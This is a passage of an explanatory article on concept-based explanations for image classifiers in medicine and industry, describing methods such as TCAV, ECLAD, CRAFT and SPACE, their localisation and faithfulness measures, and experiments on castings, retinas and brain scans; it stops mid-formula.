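# Visual concept explanations for medical and industrial image classifiers: what high-stakes use requires

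## What a concept explanation contains and who uses it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "defective" and "sound". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Their developers know the training data and the arithmetic, but cannot tell from these which visual features the trained network relies on. A visual concept explanation is an attempt to identify those features. It lists concepts, which are features that many images share and that a person can recognise (such as a crack, a pinhole or a haemorrhage), and gives a number for how strongly each one affects the prediction of a class. Some methods also mark the pixels where each concept appears.

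The explanations matter most where a wrong prediction does harm. If a classifier misses a crack in concrete, the crack goes unrepaired and water can reach the steel inside. A missed defect in a metal casting can put a weak part into service. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) mentions a collapsed structure and a faulty brake disk in a car. If the classifier misses a case of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, the patient may lose sight that treatment would have saved.

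### From pixels to a class score

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this grid through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of small filters. A filter slides across the grid and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. This produces a new grid with high numbers wherever the local pattern matches the filter. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 grids, or channels, and the stack of channels is the layer's activation map. Pooling steps between the layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping the largest value in each small block, so a cell in a deep layer summarises a large part of the image.

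Deeper layers also respond to more complicated things. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations at each layer of a network. Colours were easy to recognise at every layer, but the classifiers recognised objects and people more accurately from deeper layers.

In a common design, the network averages each channel of the last activation map over all positions, multiplies each average by a weight for the class, and adds the results to get the class's logit, or raw score. A final function converts the logits into probabilities. If a casting has a logit of 2 for "defective" and −1 for "sound", the network assigns a probability of about 95% to "defective".

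No quantity in this calculation is labelled "pinhole". If the network detects pinholes, the information is somewhere in the channels, probably in more than one. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), describes experiments in which combinations of filters identified a concept better than any single filter did.

### What a saliency map leaves out

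The older and more familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, a heat map of how much each pixel or region contributed to one prediction. A simple version takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, so a pixel appears bright if changing it slightly would change the logit a lot.

A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network detected there. On a casting, for example, the bright region might cover a scratch, a shadow and the edge of the part. In *ECLAD* (2022), Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe point out that the map doesn't show which of these pixels belong together as a scratch, or whether the network distinguishes a scratch from an edge at all. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues add that this is true even of a faithful map, meaning one that reflects what the network really uses. Each map also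 covers only one image, so drawing a conclusion about a whole class requires looking through many maps and generalising by eye.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into it. The reliability of the captions differed between networks, so a network could learn to use the object, the caption, or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed about the same, it had been using the object. They showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people recruited online and asked how important the object and the caption were to the model. Participants answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those who answered wrongly were about as likely to be very confident as those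 who answered correctly.

The test was small, with lay people and two saliency methods, and it doesn't prove that a trained inspector learns nothing from a heat map. Its human subjects rated only saliency maps, and the researchers themselves compared the concept scores with the known answer. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people were almost always right when they saw concept scores instead, but the 2017 paper describes no such trial.

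### The three parts of a concept explanation

Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe describe each concept in an explanation by an internal representation, an importance score and a set of example images.

The internal representation is a mathematical object used to decide, from the network's activations, whether an image or region contains the concept. It may be a direction in the space of activations or the centre of a cluster of similar activations. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these by defining a concept as any function that assigns an input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The representation used to compute that number can contain much more information, such as a full map of responses across the image.

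The importance score measures how strongly the concept affects the prediction of a class, but its exact meaning depends on the method. It can be the share of the class's images on which the concept raises the prediction, the concept's average contribution when added to other concepts, or the sum of individual pixels' sensitivities. Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable.

People interpret a concept by looking at its example images, since nobody can read a vector of several thousand numbers. If the examples are twenty patches of metal with small dark holes, an engineer will call the concept "pinhole". But the patches may also share a grey background, and the network may respond to that. Concepts that people define in advance carry the same risk. Nicolson and colleagues warn that a vector labelled "striped" may encode striped and red together.

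### Testing, extracting or building in

There are three families of methods, and they differ in where the concepts come from and whether the classifier already exists.

In concept testing, people supply the concepts. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on rust stains collects pictures of rust stains and measures how the trained network responds to them, without changing the network. This method can only confirm or refute suspicions that somebody already had.

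With concept extraction, users do not need to suspect a particular concept beforehand. An algorithm searches the trained network's activations for recurring patterns and returns each one as a group of example images with a score, which a person then has to interpret. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) established this approach for images in 2019. SPACE adapts ACE to industrial parts, where the size of a hole can determine whether it is a defect, and ECLAD also locates each concept within the image.

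Developers can also build the concepts into the classifier from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then derives its final prediction from them. This usually requires training images with labels for every concept. Some designs don't need these labels, but *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes that users then have to work out what the learned concepts mean.

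Poeta and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on whether you can modify the model and whether you have images with concept labels. A company that has bought a finished classifier can only test it for concepts or extract concepts from it. In their view, explanations of a finished network can't guarantee that the network uses those concepts, because nobody trained it on them.

Recent work has begun to combine the families. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a few active components at a time) to extract concepts from a network, names the concepts, and trains a bottleneck layer on them.

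### How TCAV works

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced, is the standard example of concept testing. ACE and SPACE also use its importance score. TCAV has five steps.

1. Choose a concept $C$ and collect images that show it, along with random images that serve as counterexamples. In one of the original experiments 30 pictures per concept, found with a search engine, were enough.
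2. Choose a layer $l$ of the trained network, run all these images through the network up to that layer, and record the activations $f_l(x)$. Each activation map becomes one long list of numbers. A map with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels gives a list of 25,088.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept's activations from the random ones. Its decision boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations.
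4. Take the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the concept's side. This is the concept activation vector, $v_C^l$.
5. For every image $x$ of the class $k$ under study, compute how the class logit would change if the activations moved a tiny step in the direction of the vector.

The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative. Write $a = f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$, and $h$ for the part of the network that turns activations at layer $l$ into the logit of class $k$. The derivative is then

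$$s(x) = v_C^l \cdot \nabla h(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla h(a)$ gives the logit's sensitivity to each activation, and its dot product with the concept vector gives the sensitivity along the concept's direction. For example, with two activations, a gradient of (0.4, −0.1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16. This is positive, so a little more of the concept would raise the logit for this image.

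The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{n_{+}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of images of class $k$ and $n_{+}$ is the number of those with $s(x)$ above zero. Take 100 photographs of cracked concrete and the concept "thin dark line". If the derivative is positive for 71 of them and zero or negative for 29, the score is 0.71.

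This number is the share of photographs for which the derivative is positive. It does not measure how many photographs contain a thin dark line, although the ECLAD paper describes it in roughly that way, or how much of the logit the concept accounts for. The formula ignores the size of the derivatives, so 71 tiny positive ones and 29 large negative ones would also give 0.71. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, list this among the method's limitations and propose a version that takes size into account. They also distinguish whether the network encodes the concept from whether it uses the concept for the prediction, two questions that users tend to confuse. The accuracy of the linear classifier in step 3 shows whether the network encodes the concept, but only the derivatives give evidence of whether the network uses it, since a network can encode a great deal that makes no difference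 to its output.

The procedure can also mislead users because it always returns a vector. Even a random set of photographs labelled "concept" will produce a decision boundary, a direction and a score. The expected score for such a meaningless direction is 0.5, because it is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it.

That 0.5 is an average over many random directions, and a single direction can score far from it. If only averaging and a weighted sum lie between the chosen layer and the logit, the gradient is the same for every image, so any random vector scores either 0 or 1, barring exact ties. A single score of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence. Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with new random counterexamples each time, and applied a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. They kept a concept only if the test rejected an average of 0.5. Yeh and colleagues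 describe a close variant that compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts. Under either test, an average well below 0.5 is also a finding, because it means that the concept counts against the class.

Researchers have not yet settled how many repetitions are enough. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get a value of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

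The networks trained on captioned pictures were the first test of TCAV against a known answer. For cabs, every network had relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the score for the object rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on pictures without captions. This is decent evidence that TCAV can identify what a network uses when the two cues are as distinct as a vegetable and a printed word. Cracks, stains and shadows on concrete are a harder case because they are less distinct from one another.

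### Checking a model and checking a prediction

An engineer or developer who checks a model before deployment wants to know what it has learned in general. The SPACE paper describes how this is done for castings. The engineer trains the classifier, runs the extraction method on it, and gets groups of example images with scores. An expert on the castings then looks through the highest-scoring groups. The engineer hopes they show pinholes. If they show a background colour or a serial number instead, the classifier has found a shortcut, and the engineer can change the training data and retrain. No decision about a casting depends on the result yet, so there is time to look at hundreds of images.

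An inspector on a production line must accept or overrule a classifier's prediction for a single casting, and a clinician must do the same for a patient's retinal photograph. Neither can retrain the classifier, and both need to know which concept in the image led to the prediction. The ECLAD paper gives an example of a reviewer without this information. A classifier wrongly rejects a part that has a darkened edge and, elsewhere, a shiny patch, and the reviewer blames the edge when the patch caused the rejection.

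A TCAV score is of little help to the inspector. A score of 0.71 for the class means that the concept did not raise the logit on 29 of every 100 images, and today's image may be one of them. The derivative can be computed for a single image, but its sign shows only how the logit would respond to more of the concept, so it can be positive for a slab with no crack. An explanation of one prediction has to take into account whether the concept is present. Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), an extraction method that Kůr and colleagues analyse, does this by multiplying how strongly a concept appears in the image by the concept's weight for the class. But these contributions add up to the logit for an approximate reconstruction of the network's activations, which may differ from the original logit.

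In medicine, explanations are often justified as a way to build trust. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) attributes the slow adoption of accurate classifiers mainly to doctors' refusal to rely on decisions they don't understand. This may explain the slow adoption, but an explanation that makes a doctor more willing to accept a prediction is useful only if the prediction is reliable.

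A concept explanation must meet several requirements before an engineer or a clinician can act on it. It must show where in the image a concept lies. Its scores must be faithful to what the classifier uses, and it must expose any cues the classifier uses but should not. For a clinician, it must name findings that clinicians recognise. It must be consistent, so that the same model and the same relevant evidence yield the same explanation. It must not encourage overtrust, which means accepting a system's output more often than its reliability warrants. It must also meet any legal requirements for explanations and human oversight.

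## Showing where in the image a concept lies

Localising a concept means marking the pixels it occupies in an image. The result is a concept mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel the method assigns to the concept and a 0 elsewhere. Some methods instead produce a graded map, with higher values where the concept is stronger, which a user can turn into a mask by choosing a cut-off.

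A method that localises concepts marks where in the image a casting's pinhole lies, say, 40 pixels near the rim, instead of only detecting that there is one. Even a correct location doesn't show that the classifier relied on the pinhole, since a network can encode a concept without using it.

The mask is meant to explain the network, so it should mark whatever pixels the network treats as "pinhole". These may differ from the outline a person would draw around the pinhole, which is what an engineer usually wants the mask to match. If the network responds to the shadow beside the hole, a mask on the shadow explains the network correctly but doesn't show where the defect is.

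### What goes wrong without a location

Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue for localisation mainly through the example of the casting with a darkened edge and a shiny patch. If the explanation reports only that the casting contains an important concept, "unusual brightness", the reviewer could notice the dark edge and stop looking. Engineers acting on that reading might collect more pictures of sound parts with dark edges and retrain the classifier. It would still reject parts with shiny patches, which were the actual cause of the rejections. With a mask marking the patch, the reviewer would have had no reason to blame the edge.

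This case is invented, and the paper reports no trial in which inspectors made the mistake. The mistake is plausible, though, because the dark edge looks more like a defect than the patch does.

A faithful saliency map would also have highlighted the patch. The concept mask adds a link to other images, so the reviewer can retrieve every casting in which the network encoded some region the same way and see whether those regions are scratches, reflections or something else.

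Localisation also helps check a concept's name, because a map shows whether "pinhole" covers the holes or the grey background around them. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that this is hard to judge from a TCAV score alone.

### How ECLAD makes a mask

ACE, the older extraction method, localises concepts only indirectly. It cuts each image into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, enlarges each patch, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting activations. To find a concept in a new image, a user has to cut up that image too and test every patch. The resulting mask therefore follows the colour boundaries in the image, which may differ from those the network relies on.

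ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors) skips the patches and describes every pixel by the network's own activations. It starts with several layers at different depths, four in the published experiments. Deep layers have small grids, so ECLAD enlarges each layer's activation map to the size of the image, filling in the new positions with weighted averages of the nearest old values. It then stacks the enlarged maps:

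$$d_x = [\,U(a_1),\; U(a_2),\; U(a_3),\; U(a_4)\,]$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the activation maps of image $x$ at the four layers, and $U$ is the enlargement. At each pixel $p$, the stack holds a list of numbers $d_x(p)$, called the local aggregated descriptor. For VGG16, one of the networks in the study, the four layers have 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, so each descriptor has 1,408 numbers. These numbers summarise how the network encodes the pixel and its surroundings, from simple textures to whole shapes.

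ECLAD then clusters the descriptors. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 50,176 descriptors, and ECLAD processes two images at a time with a version of the k-means algorithm. K-means starts from a set number of centres, assigns every descriptor to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The final centres, or centroids, are the concepts. In the experiments, ECLAD extracted ten concepts for the whole dataset, using at most 200 images per class.

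With the centroids fixed, locating a concept takes only a comparison of distances. Pixel $p$ belongs to concept $c$ if the centroid $\gamma_c$ is the nearest:

$$m_x^c(p) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \lVert d_x(p) - \gamma_c \rVert \le \lVert d_x(p) - \gamma_q \rVert \ \text{ for every concept } q, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In a simplified example, each descriptor has two numbers, and the centroids are (1.0, 0.1) for "pinhole", (0.3, 0.8) for "edge" and (0.1, 0.1) for "background". A pixel with the descriptor (0.9, 0.2) is 0.14 from "pinhole" and more than 0.8 from the other two, so it goes into the pinhole mask.

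Every pixel goes into some mask because the rule has no "none of these" option. If a pixel in a new kind of stain has the descriptor (0.6, 2.0), the nearest centroid is "edge", at a distance of 1.24, so ECLAD will mark it as an edge. The published method does not include a warning for such cases, but an engineer who also records the distances would notice that this pixel is far from every centroid.

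The last step turns masks into importance scores. For each pixel, ECLAD multiplies the descriptor by the matching gradients of the class score, which gives the pixel's sensitivity:

$$s_k(p) = g_k(p) \cdot d_x(p)$$

where $g_k(p)$ collects the gradients for class $k$ at the same four layers. It then averages the sensitivities over all pixels in the concept's masks, once for images of class $k$ and once for all other images, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose that pinhole pixels average 0.8 towards "defective" in defective castings and 0.1 in sound ones, where the mask picks up a few stray specks. The difference is 0.7. Background pixels might average 0.3 in both groups, which leaves 0. Finally ECLAD takes each concept's largest difference over the classes and divides it by the largest in the whole run, so here "pinhole" would score 1.0 and "background" 0.

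Since the score averages over pixels, small concepts such as pinholes do not score lower just for being small. The final division always gives at least one concept a score of magnitude 1, even when all of them are weak. For a single image, the average sensitivity within the mask serves as a local score, so an inspector can get both a location and a number for each casting.

ECLAD processes new images faster than ACE, which matters on a production line. It needs one pass through the network, then enlarges the activation maps and compares distances. ACE cuts an image into 15, 50 and 80 patches in turn and needs a pass for each patch it keeps. However, ECLAD needs a lot of memory, since the descriptors of one image come to about 70 million numbers with VGG16. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) builds on the same descriptors and uses the masks to explain individual images.

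### What blurs the mask

A deep layer spreads a feature over a wider area than the feature occupies. Posada-Moreno and colleagues call this a halo, and they varied ECLAD's settings to see what reduces it. Most of their examples come from a network trained on artificial pictures of letters.

With a single deep layer, the masks had strong haloes, and small symbols that the network had encoded at middle depths disappeared from the list of concepts. A single shallow layer gave crisp masks of features that people would not call concepts, such as the left edges of shapes. Combining two or three layers still mixed up some letters. With four or more layers, the letters separated, and adding layers shrank the haloes further. The researchers used four to save computation. Smoother or rougher enlargement methods changed the outlines but not which concepts appeared.

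The user also has to choose the number of clusters, which affects what each mask covers. With five clusters, several unimportant symbols shared one mask. With 50, the letter B was split into one concept for its centre and another for its surroundings. Both concepts kept high importance scores, so the engineer would not have missed the letter, but neither mask outlined it. A crack could be split in the same way, into a dark core and a rim of normal concrete.

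Enlarging a coarse grid adds no detail, so fine detail has to come from the shallower layers. In VGG16, one cell covers 4 by 4 pixels of the image in the shallowest of the four layers and 32 by 32 in the deepest. Networks also differ in how well they preserve position, and the ECLAD paper lists this dependence on network design as a limitation. No explanation method can recover detail that the developer discarded before the image reached the classifier. If a retinal photograph 3,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, a lesion 20 pixels across ends up about one and a half pixels wide.

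### Castings, retinas and leather

Posada-Moreno and colleagues published ECLAD in *Pattern Recognition* in November 2023. For the casting and retinopathy examples, they trained a DenseNet-121 network on each dataset, extracted ten concepts, and compared these by eye with the cues experts use. Their 2022 preprint has no experiment on concrete.

On castings, the most important concept, with a score of 1.0, covered the defects in rejected parts, with pinholes, scratches and deformed edges all grouped together. The second, at 0.49, covered the well-formed inner edges of sound parts but not deformed ones. The background was a separate concept, with a score of 0.00.

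This result is reassuring for an engineer checking the model, particularly the zero for the background. It is less useful to an inspector. The mask shows where the defect is, but the label "defect" adds little to the classifier's output, and the inspector still has to work out whether the marked pixels are a pinhole or a scratch. The three kinds of defect may have been grouped together because the network doesn't distinguish them, or because ten clusters were too few to separate them. A run with more clusters would help to decide which, but the paper doesn't report one for castings.

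The retinopathy network assigned photographs from APTOS, a public dataset, to five grades of severity. Its top concept (1.0) matched microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. The second (0.8) matched yellowish deposits called hard exudates. Two more, at 0.7 and 0.57, covered different formations of blood vessels. None of the ten concepts corresponded specifically to large haemorrhages, although specialists use these for grading.

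Posada-Moreno and colleagues infer that the network uses fewer cues than a specialist would. That may be right, but they also warn that relevant features can end up in one cluster when the number of concepts is too small for the task. Haemorrhages could therefore be missing because the network doesn't use them or because the number of concepts was set to ten. A clinician who took the list at face value might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores haemorrhages.

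Neither test compared the masks with outlines drawn by an expert, so both rely on the researchers' judgement that the masks highlighted the right things. The researchers did have such outlines for leather, because the MVTec collection of industrial photographs includes pixel-level annotations of the defects. They ran ECLAD, ACE and a third method, ConceptShap, on networks of five designs with 20 random seeds each. ECLAD's concept masks matched the annotations about as closely as ACE's overall and more closely than ConceptShap's, by the researchers' measure. They name leather as one of the simple cases in which ACE did better, because the defects have clear boundaries that a method cutting along colour edges finds easily.

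On real photographs with an independent record of where the defects were, the older method produced better masks. ECLAD's advantage should be larger where a defect has no clean outline, such as a gradual discolouration, but the paper's evidence for this comes from artificial letters.

### Concept maps in CRAFT and Visual-TCAV

Other extraction methods have since added maps of their own. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), start from random crops of the images that the network assigns to a class. They collect the crops' activations in a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

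$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, expressed as a pattern of activations, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the image's activations.

To locate a concept in an image, CRAFT calculates how the concept's amount would change if each pixel changed. The amounts come from an optimisation and have no formula to differentiate directly, so CRAFT differentiates the conditions that the best solution must satisfy, a technique known as implicit differentiation. It can then apply an ordinary saliency method, such as Grad-CAM, to the amount of a concept instead of the class score. This produces a separate heat map for each concept, with the same resolution and faults as the saliency method.

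One example in the CRAFT paper resembles the misjudged casting. A network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A standard heat map showed which pixels influenced the label, but not why. CRAFT marked two concepts in separate parts of the image. The network had encoded the ground like the dirt in pictures of shovels, and the legs of the spacesuit like the ski trousers of people clearing snow.

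Visual-TCAV starts from concepts that the user supplies as example pictures. It averages the activations of the examples, subtracts the average for random pictures, and then averages over positions to get one weight $p_k$ per channel $k$. The concept map is the weighted sum of the new image's channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k p_k\, a_k\Big)$$

where $a_k$ is the image's activation map in channel $k$. The method then rescales the map so that 1 means about as strong as in the user's own examples and 0 means no stronger than in the negative ones. A picture without the concept should therefore give a dark map, whereas ECLAD has to put every pixel somewhere.

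The formula for $M$ contains no class score, so the map alone can't show how much a concept contributes to the prediction. De Santis and colleagues compute that contribution separately and use the map only to restrict the calculation to the right region. Two concepts can have nearly the same map but very different contributions. In one case, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian. The map showed where the network detected "spotted", and the separate calculation attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" score to that concept.

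Visual-TCAV also faces the same conflict between detail and meaning as ECLAD. Shallow layers gave finer maps of church pews but hardly detected cars. ECLAD combines layers, while Visual-TCAV shows the maps for several layers side by side for the user to compare. Visual-TCAV also requires someone to collect example pictures, from 30 to 200 per concept in these experiments.

Fel and colleagues used an existing benchmark to test whether the maps help people. Participants studied some images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, then had to predict how the network would classify new images. One group saw CRAFT's concepts with the maps, and another saw the concepts alone.

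| Task | No explanation | Concepts only | Concepts and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (a biased network) | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| Leaves (cues unfamiliar to lay people) | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox (complex errors) | 60% | 53% | 52% |

The percentages are average accuracy over three sessions. Maps clearly helped on the first task, where the network had a bias for people to discover. On the leaf task, nearly all the benefit came from the concepts, and on the fox task, people did worse with either explanation than with none. The participants were not inspectors or doctors, and their task was to predict the network's output, not to catch its mistakes. Still, the first row is the best evidence here that people can learn something from a location that they don't learn from a list of concepts.

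### Measuring location when the defect is tiny

The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It divides the number of pixels that the mask $A$ and the expert's outline $B$ have in common by the number that lie in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels falls inside one cell of a coarse map, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, the best the map can do is light up that cell and no other. A clinician who looked there would find the lesion, but the IoU is only 2.4%, because the lesion fills 25 of the cell's 1,024 pixels. A defect of 150 by 150 pixels that fits inside a block of 25 lit cells would score 88% on the same grid, only because it is larger.

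*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses two other measures. The pointing game measures how often the brightest pixel of a map lies inside the expert's outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of the map's total brightness that lies inside the outline.

The pointing game ignores the size of the highlighted region, which makes it the better of the two for small defects, but it needs a margin of error. After smoothing, the brightest pixel will be near the centre of the highlighted cell, and a lesion in the cell's corner can be 16 pixels away. This would be a miss under the strict rule but a hit with a margin of about half a cell, which is the right result if the purpose is to show somebody where to look.

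Relevance mass has the same weakness as IoU. If the map's brightness is spread evenly across the cell, only 2.4% of it falls on the lesion. But the lesion takes up just 0.05% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so that share is 49 times what a uniformly grey map would give it. For tiny defects, a study should report this ratio alongside the raw percentage.

Overlap scores also do not measure how far apart two masks are. When the masks do not overlap, the IoU is zero, whether they are two pixels apart or two hundred. Posada-Moreno and colleagues encountered this problem with networks that respond to the surroundings of a shape. One network distinguished the letter C from the letter O by the gap on the right, so the mask for C covered the gap and missed the letter. Their alternative sums the distances from every pixel in each mask to the nearest pixel in the other, then averages the sums over the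 images. The result is zero for identical masks and grows as they move apart.

This works well for displaced masks, but the measure is a sum, so large masks produce large totals. In the lesion example, 999 pixels of the lit cell lie outside the lesion, and each adds its distance. Dividing the total by the number of pixels would make small and large defects easier to compare.

When a clinician only needs to find the lesion, it is enough to count how many lesions the map hits within the margin and how many other spots it marks per image. The second count is necessary because a map that marked the whole retina would hit every lesion. IoU is better when someone will measure the marked region, for example to estimate the length of a crack, and the map then needs much finer cells.

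### Better location without greater faithfulness

All of these scores compare a map with an expert's outline, which contains no information about the classifier. If a classifier relies on a cue outside the tumour, a faithful map will mark that cue and score badly, while a map that covers the tumour will score well even though it misleads viewers about what the classifier used. Akter and colleagues make this objection in their October 2026 paper and support it with an experiment on brain scans.

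The researchers used 3,064 magnetic resonance images from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour (meningioma, glioma or pituitary) that radiologists had outlined. They trained two versions of the same network (ResNet-50) to identify the tumour type, one in the ordinary way and one with an additional objective, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. This objective rewards heat maps that flip or crop along with the scan and differ from the maps of other scans. The researchers did not use the tumour outlines to train either version. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four, so that no patient's images were used for both training and testing in the same round.

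Three tests measured the maps' faithfulness by altering the images and checking how the network's output changed. The insertion test begins with an image without the original content and restores the pixels, brightest in the map first. If the map is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should rise early. The deletion test removes the brightest pixels first, and the probability should fall early. IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole regions, starting with those ranked highest in the map.

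| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency objective | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localisation scores rose for all three tumour types, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved overall, though it fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for meningiomas, while deletion got worse and IROF did not change. Someone reading only the first three rows of the table would conclude that the explanations had improved.

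Both networks classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest pixel in the map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with the added objective. The networks may have used a shortcut, because earlier researchers had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The maps may also be too coarse to locate small tumours. They come from the last stage of the network, where a scan of 384 by 384 pixels shrinks to 12 by 12 cells, and a small tumour may fill only part of one cell. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know whether the networks used anything outside the tumour.

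The experiment used only one dataset, one network design, one kind of heat map and one random seed. The faithfulness scores also varied more between groups of patients than between the two networks. The standard deviation of the deletion score was 0.07 for both networks, and the difference between them was 0.05. The results therefore show a clear gain in localisation without a clear gain in faithfulness, though they don't show that faithfulness stayed the same or got worse. This is enough to support the paper's recommendation to measure the two separately and report any disagreement.

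The experiment tested saliency maps, not concept masks, and it changed the network's training in order to change the maps. ECLAD does not change the network. It computes its masks from the activations, so nothing pushes them towards the places that experts would mark, which removes one source of false reassurance. But an ECLAD mask only shows where the network encodes similar things in a similar way. The importance score is meant to measure whether the prediction depends on those pixels, and it can be wrong even if the mask is perfect.

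It is hard to test whether a classifier relies on a concept in a single image without knowing where the concept lies. Suppose a classifier rejects a metal casting that has a shiny patch and a dark edge. A mask marks the pixels the engineer needs to change. The engineer can cover the patch with ordinary metal texture and run the classifier again, then restore the patch and do the same to the edge. If the casting passes only when the patch is covered, the patch caused the rejection.

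In such a test, the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the alteration itself. Akter and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for the perturbations in their study. The engineer can reduce the risk by copying the texture from a defect-free casting photographed in the same position. The engineer can also check for the problem by making the same repair on an unremarkable part of the surface, where it should not change the network's output.

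## Scoring what the classifier uses: the concrete crack example

Two explanations of one classifier can give the same concept opposite importance scores. Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran two extraction methods, ACE and SPACE, on the same classifier of concrete photographs. In SPACE's explanation, only cracks mattered, while in ACE's, most of the crack concepts counted against the label "cracked". An engineer deciding whether to use the classifier would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the method.

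### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier uses, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose a network labels concrete "cracked" because the photographs of cracked slabs happen to be slightly darker. An explanation that shows cracks would be plausible but unfaithful. One that shows dark, unbroken concrete would be faithful, but many engineers would dismiss it as a fault in the method.

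People can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In *A post-hoc analysis of a deep learning approach for crack identification*, Sohaib, Hasan and Zheng explain a concrete classifier with a decision tree and heat maps of relevant pixels, and write that this gives the expert confidence. But an expert who sees a highlighted crack can't tell whether the network's output would have been different without the crack.

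Completeness is how much of the prediction the listed concepts account for. One way to measure it is to pass only those concepts to the rest of the network and see how much accuracy remains. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of photographs, and on 89% when it receives only the listed concepts. If the two classes are equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The concepts then account for 39 of the 49 percentage points above guessing, or about 80%.

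A complete explanation can still omit something the network has learned. ConceptShap, an extraction method designed around completeness, compresses the network's activations into a few dimensions that preserve its accuracy and treats each dimension as a concept. The ECLAD paper reports ConceptShap's results on a network that separates pictures of the letter A from pictures of the letter B. ConceptShap returned two concepts for B and none for A, since detecting B is enough to sort the pictures.

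A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. The network may use both the cracks that SPACE found and something that SPACE left out. For safety, the omission matters as much as the score, because the missing concept could be a shortcut that fails on another bridge.

### How ACE and SPACE arrive at a score

Both methods cut up images of one class, turn each piece into a full-size input for the network, group the pieces by the network's activations and score each group with TCAV. They carry out almost every step differently.

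| Step | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Superpixels, which are irregular patches that follow colour and brightness boundaries | A grid of equal squares, of which the method keeps the top 10% by heat-map score |
| Filling the input | Pads the patch to a rectangle and stretches it to full size | Repeats the square at its original scale until it fills the image |
| Grouping | k-means, with the number of groups set in advance | OPTICS, which finds dense groups and can leave outliers out |
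| Comparison images for TCAV | Whole images chosen at random | Random squares from the other classes, repeated in the same way |
| Importance score | Average TCAV score | Average TCAV score |

SPACE ranks its squares with Grad-CAM, a common saliency method. Grad-CAM gives each channel of a late layer a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all positions in that channel. It adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For a square $o$ and a heat map $S$, SPACE then computes

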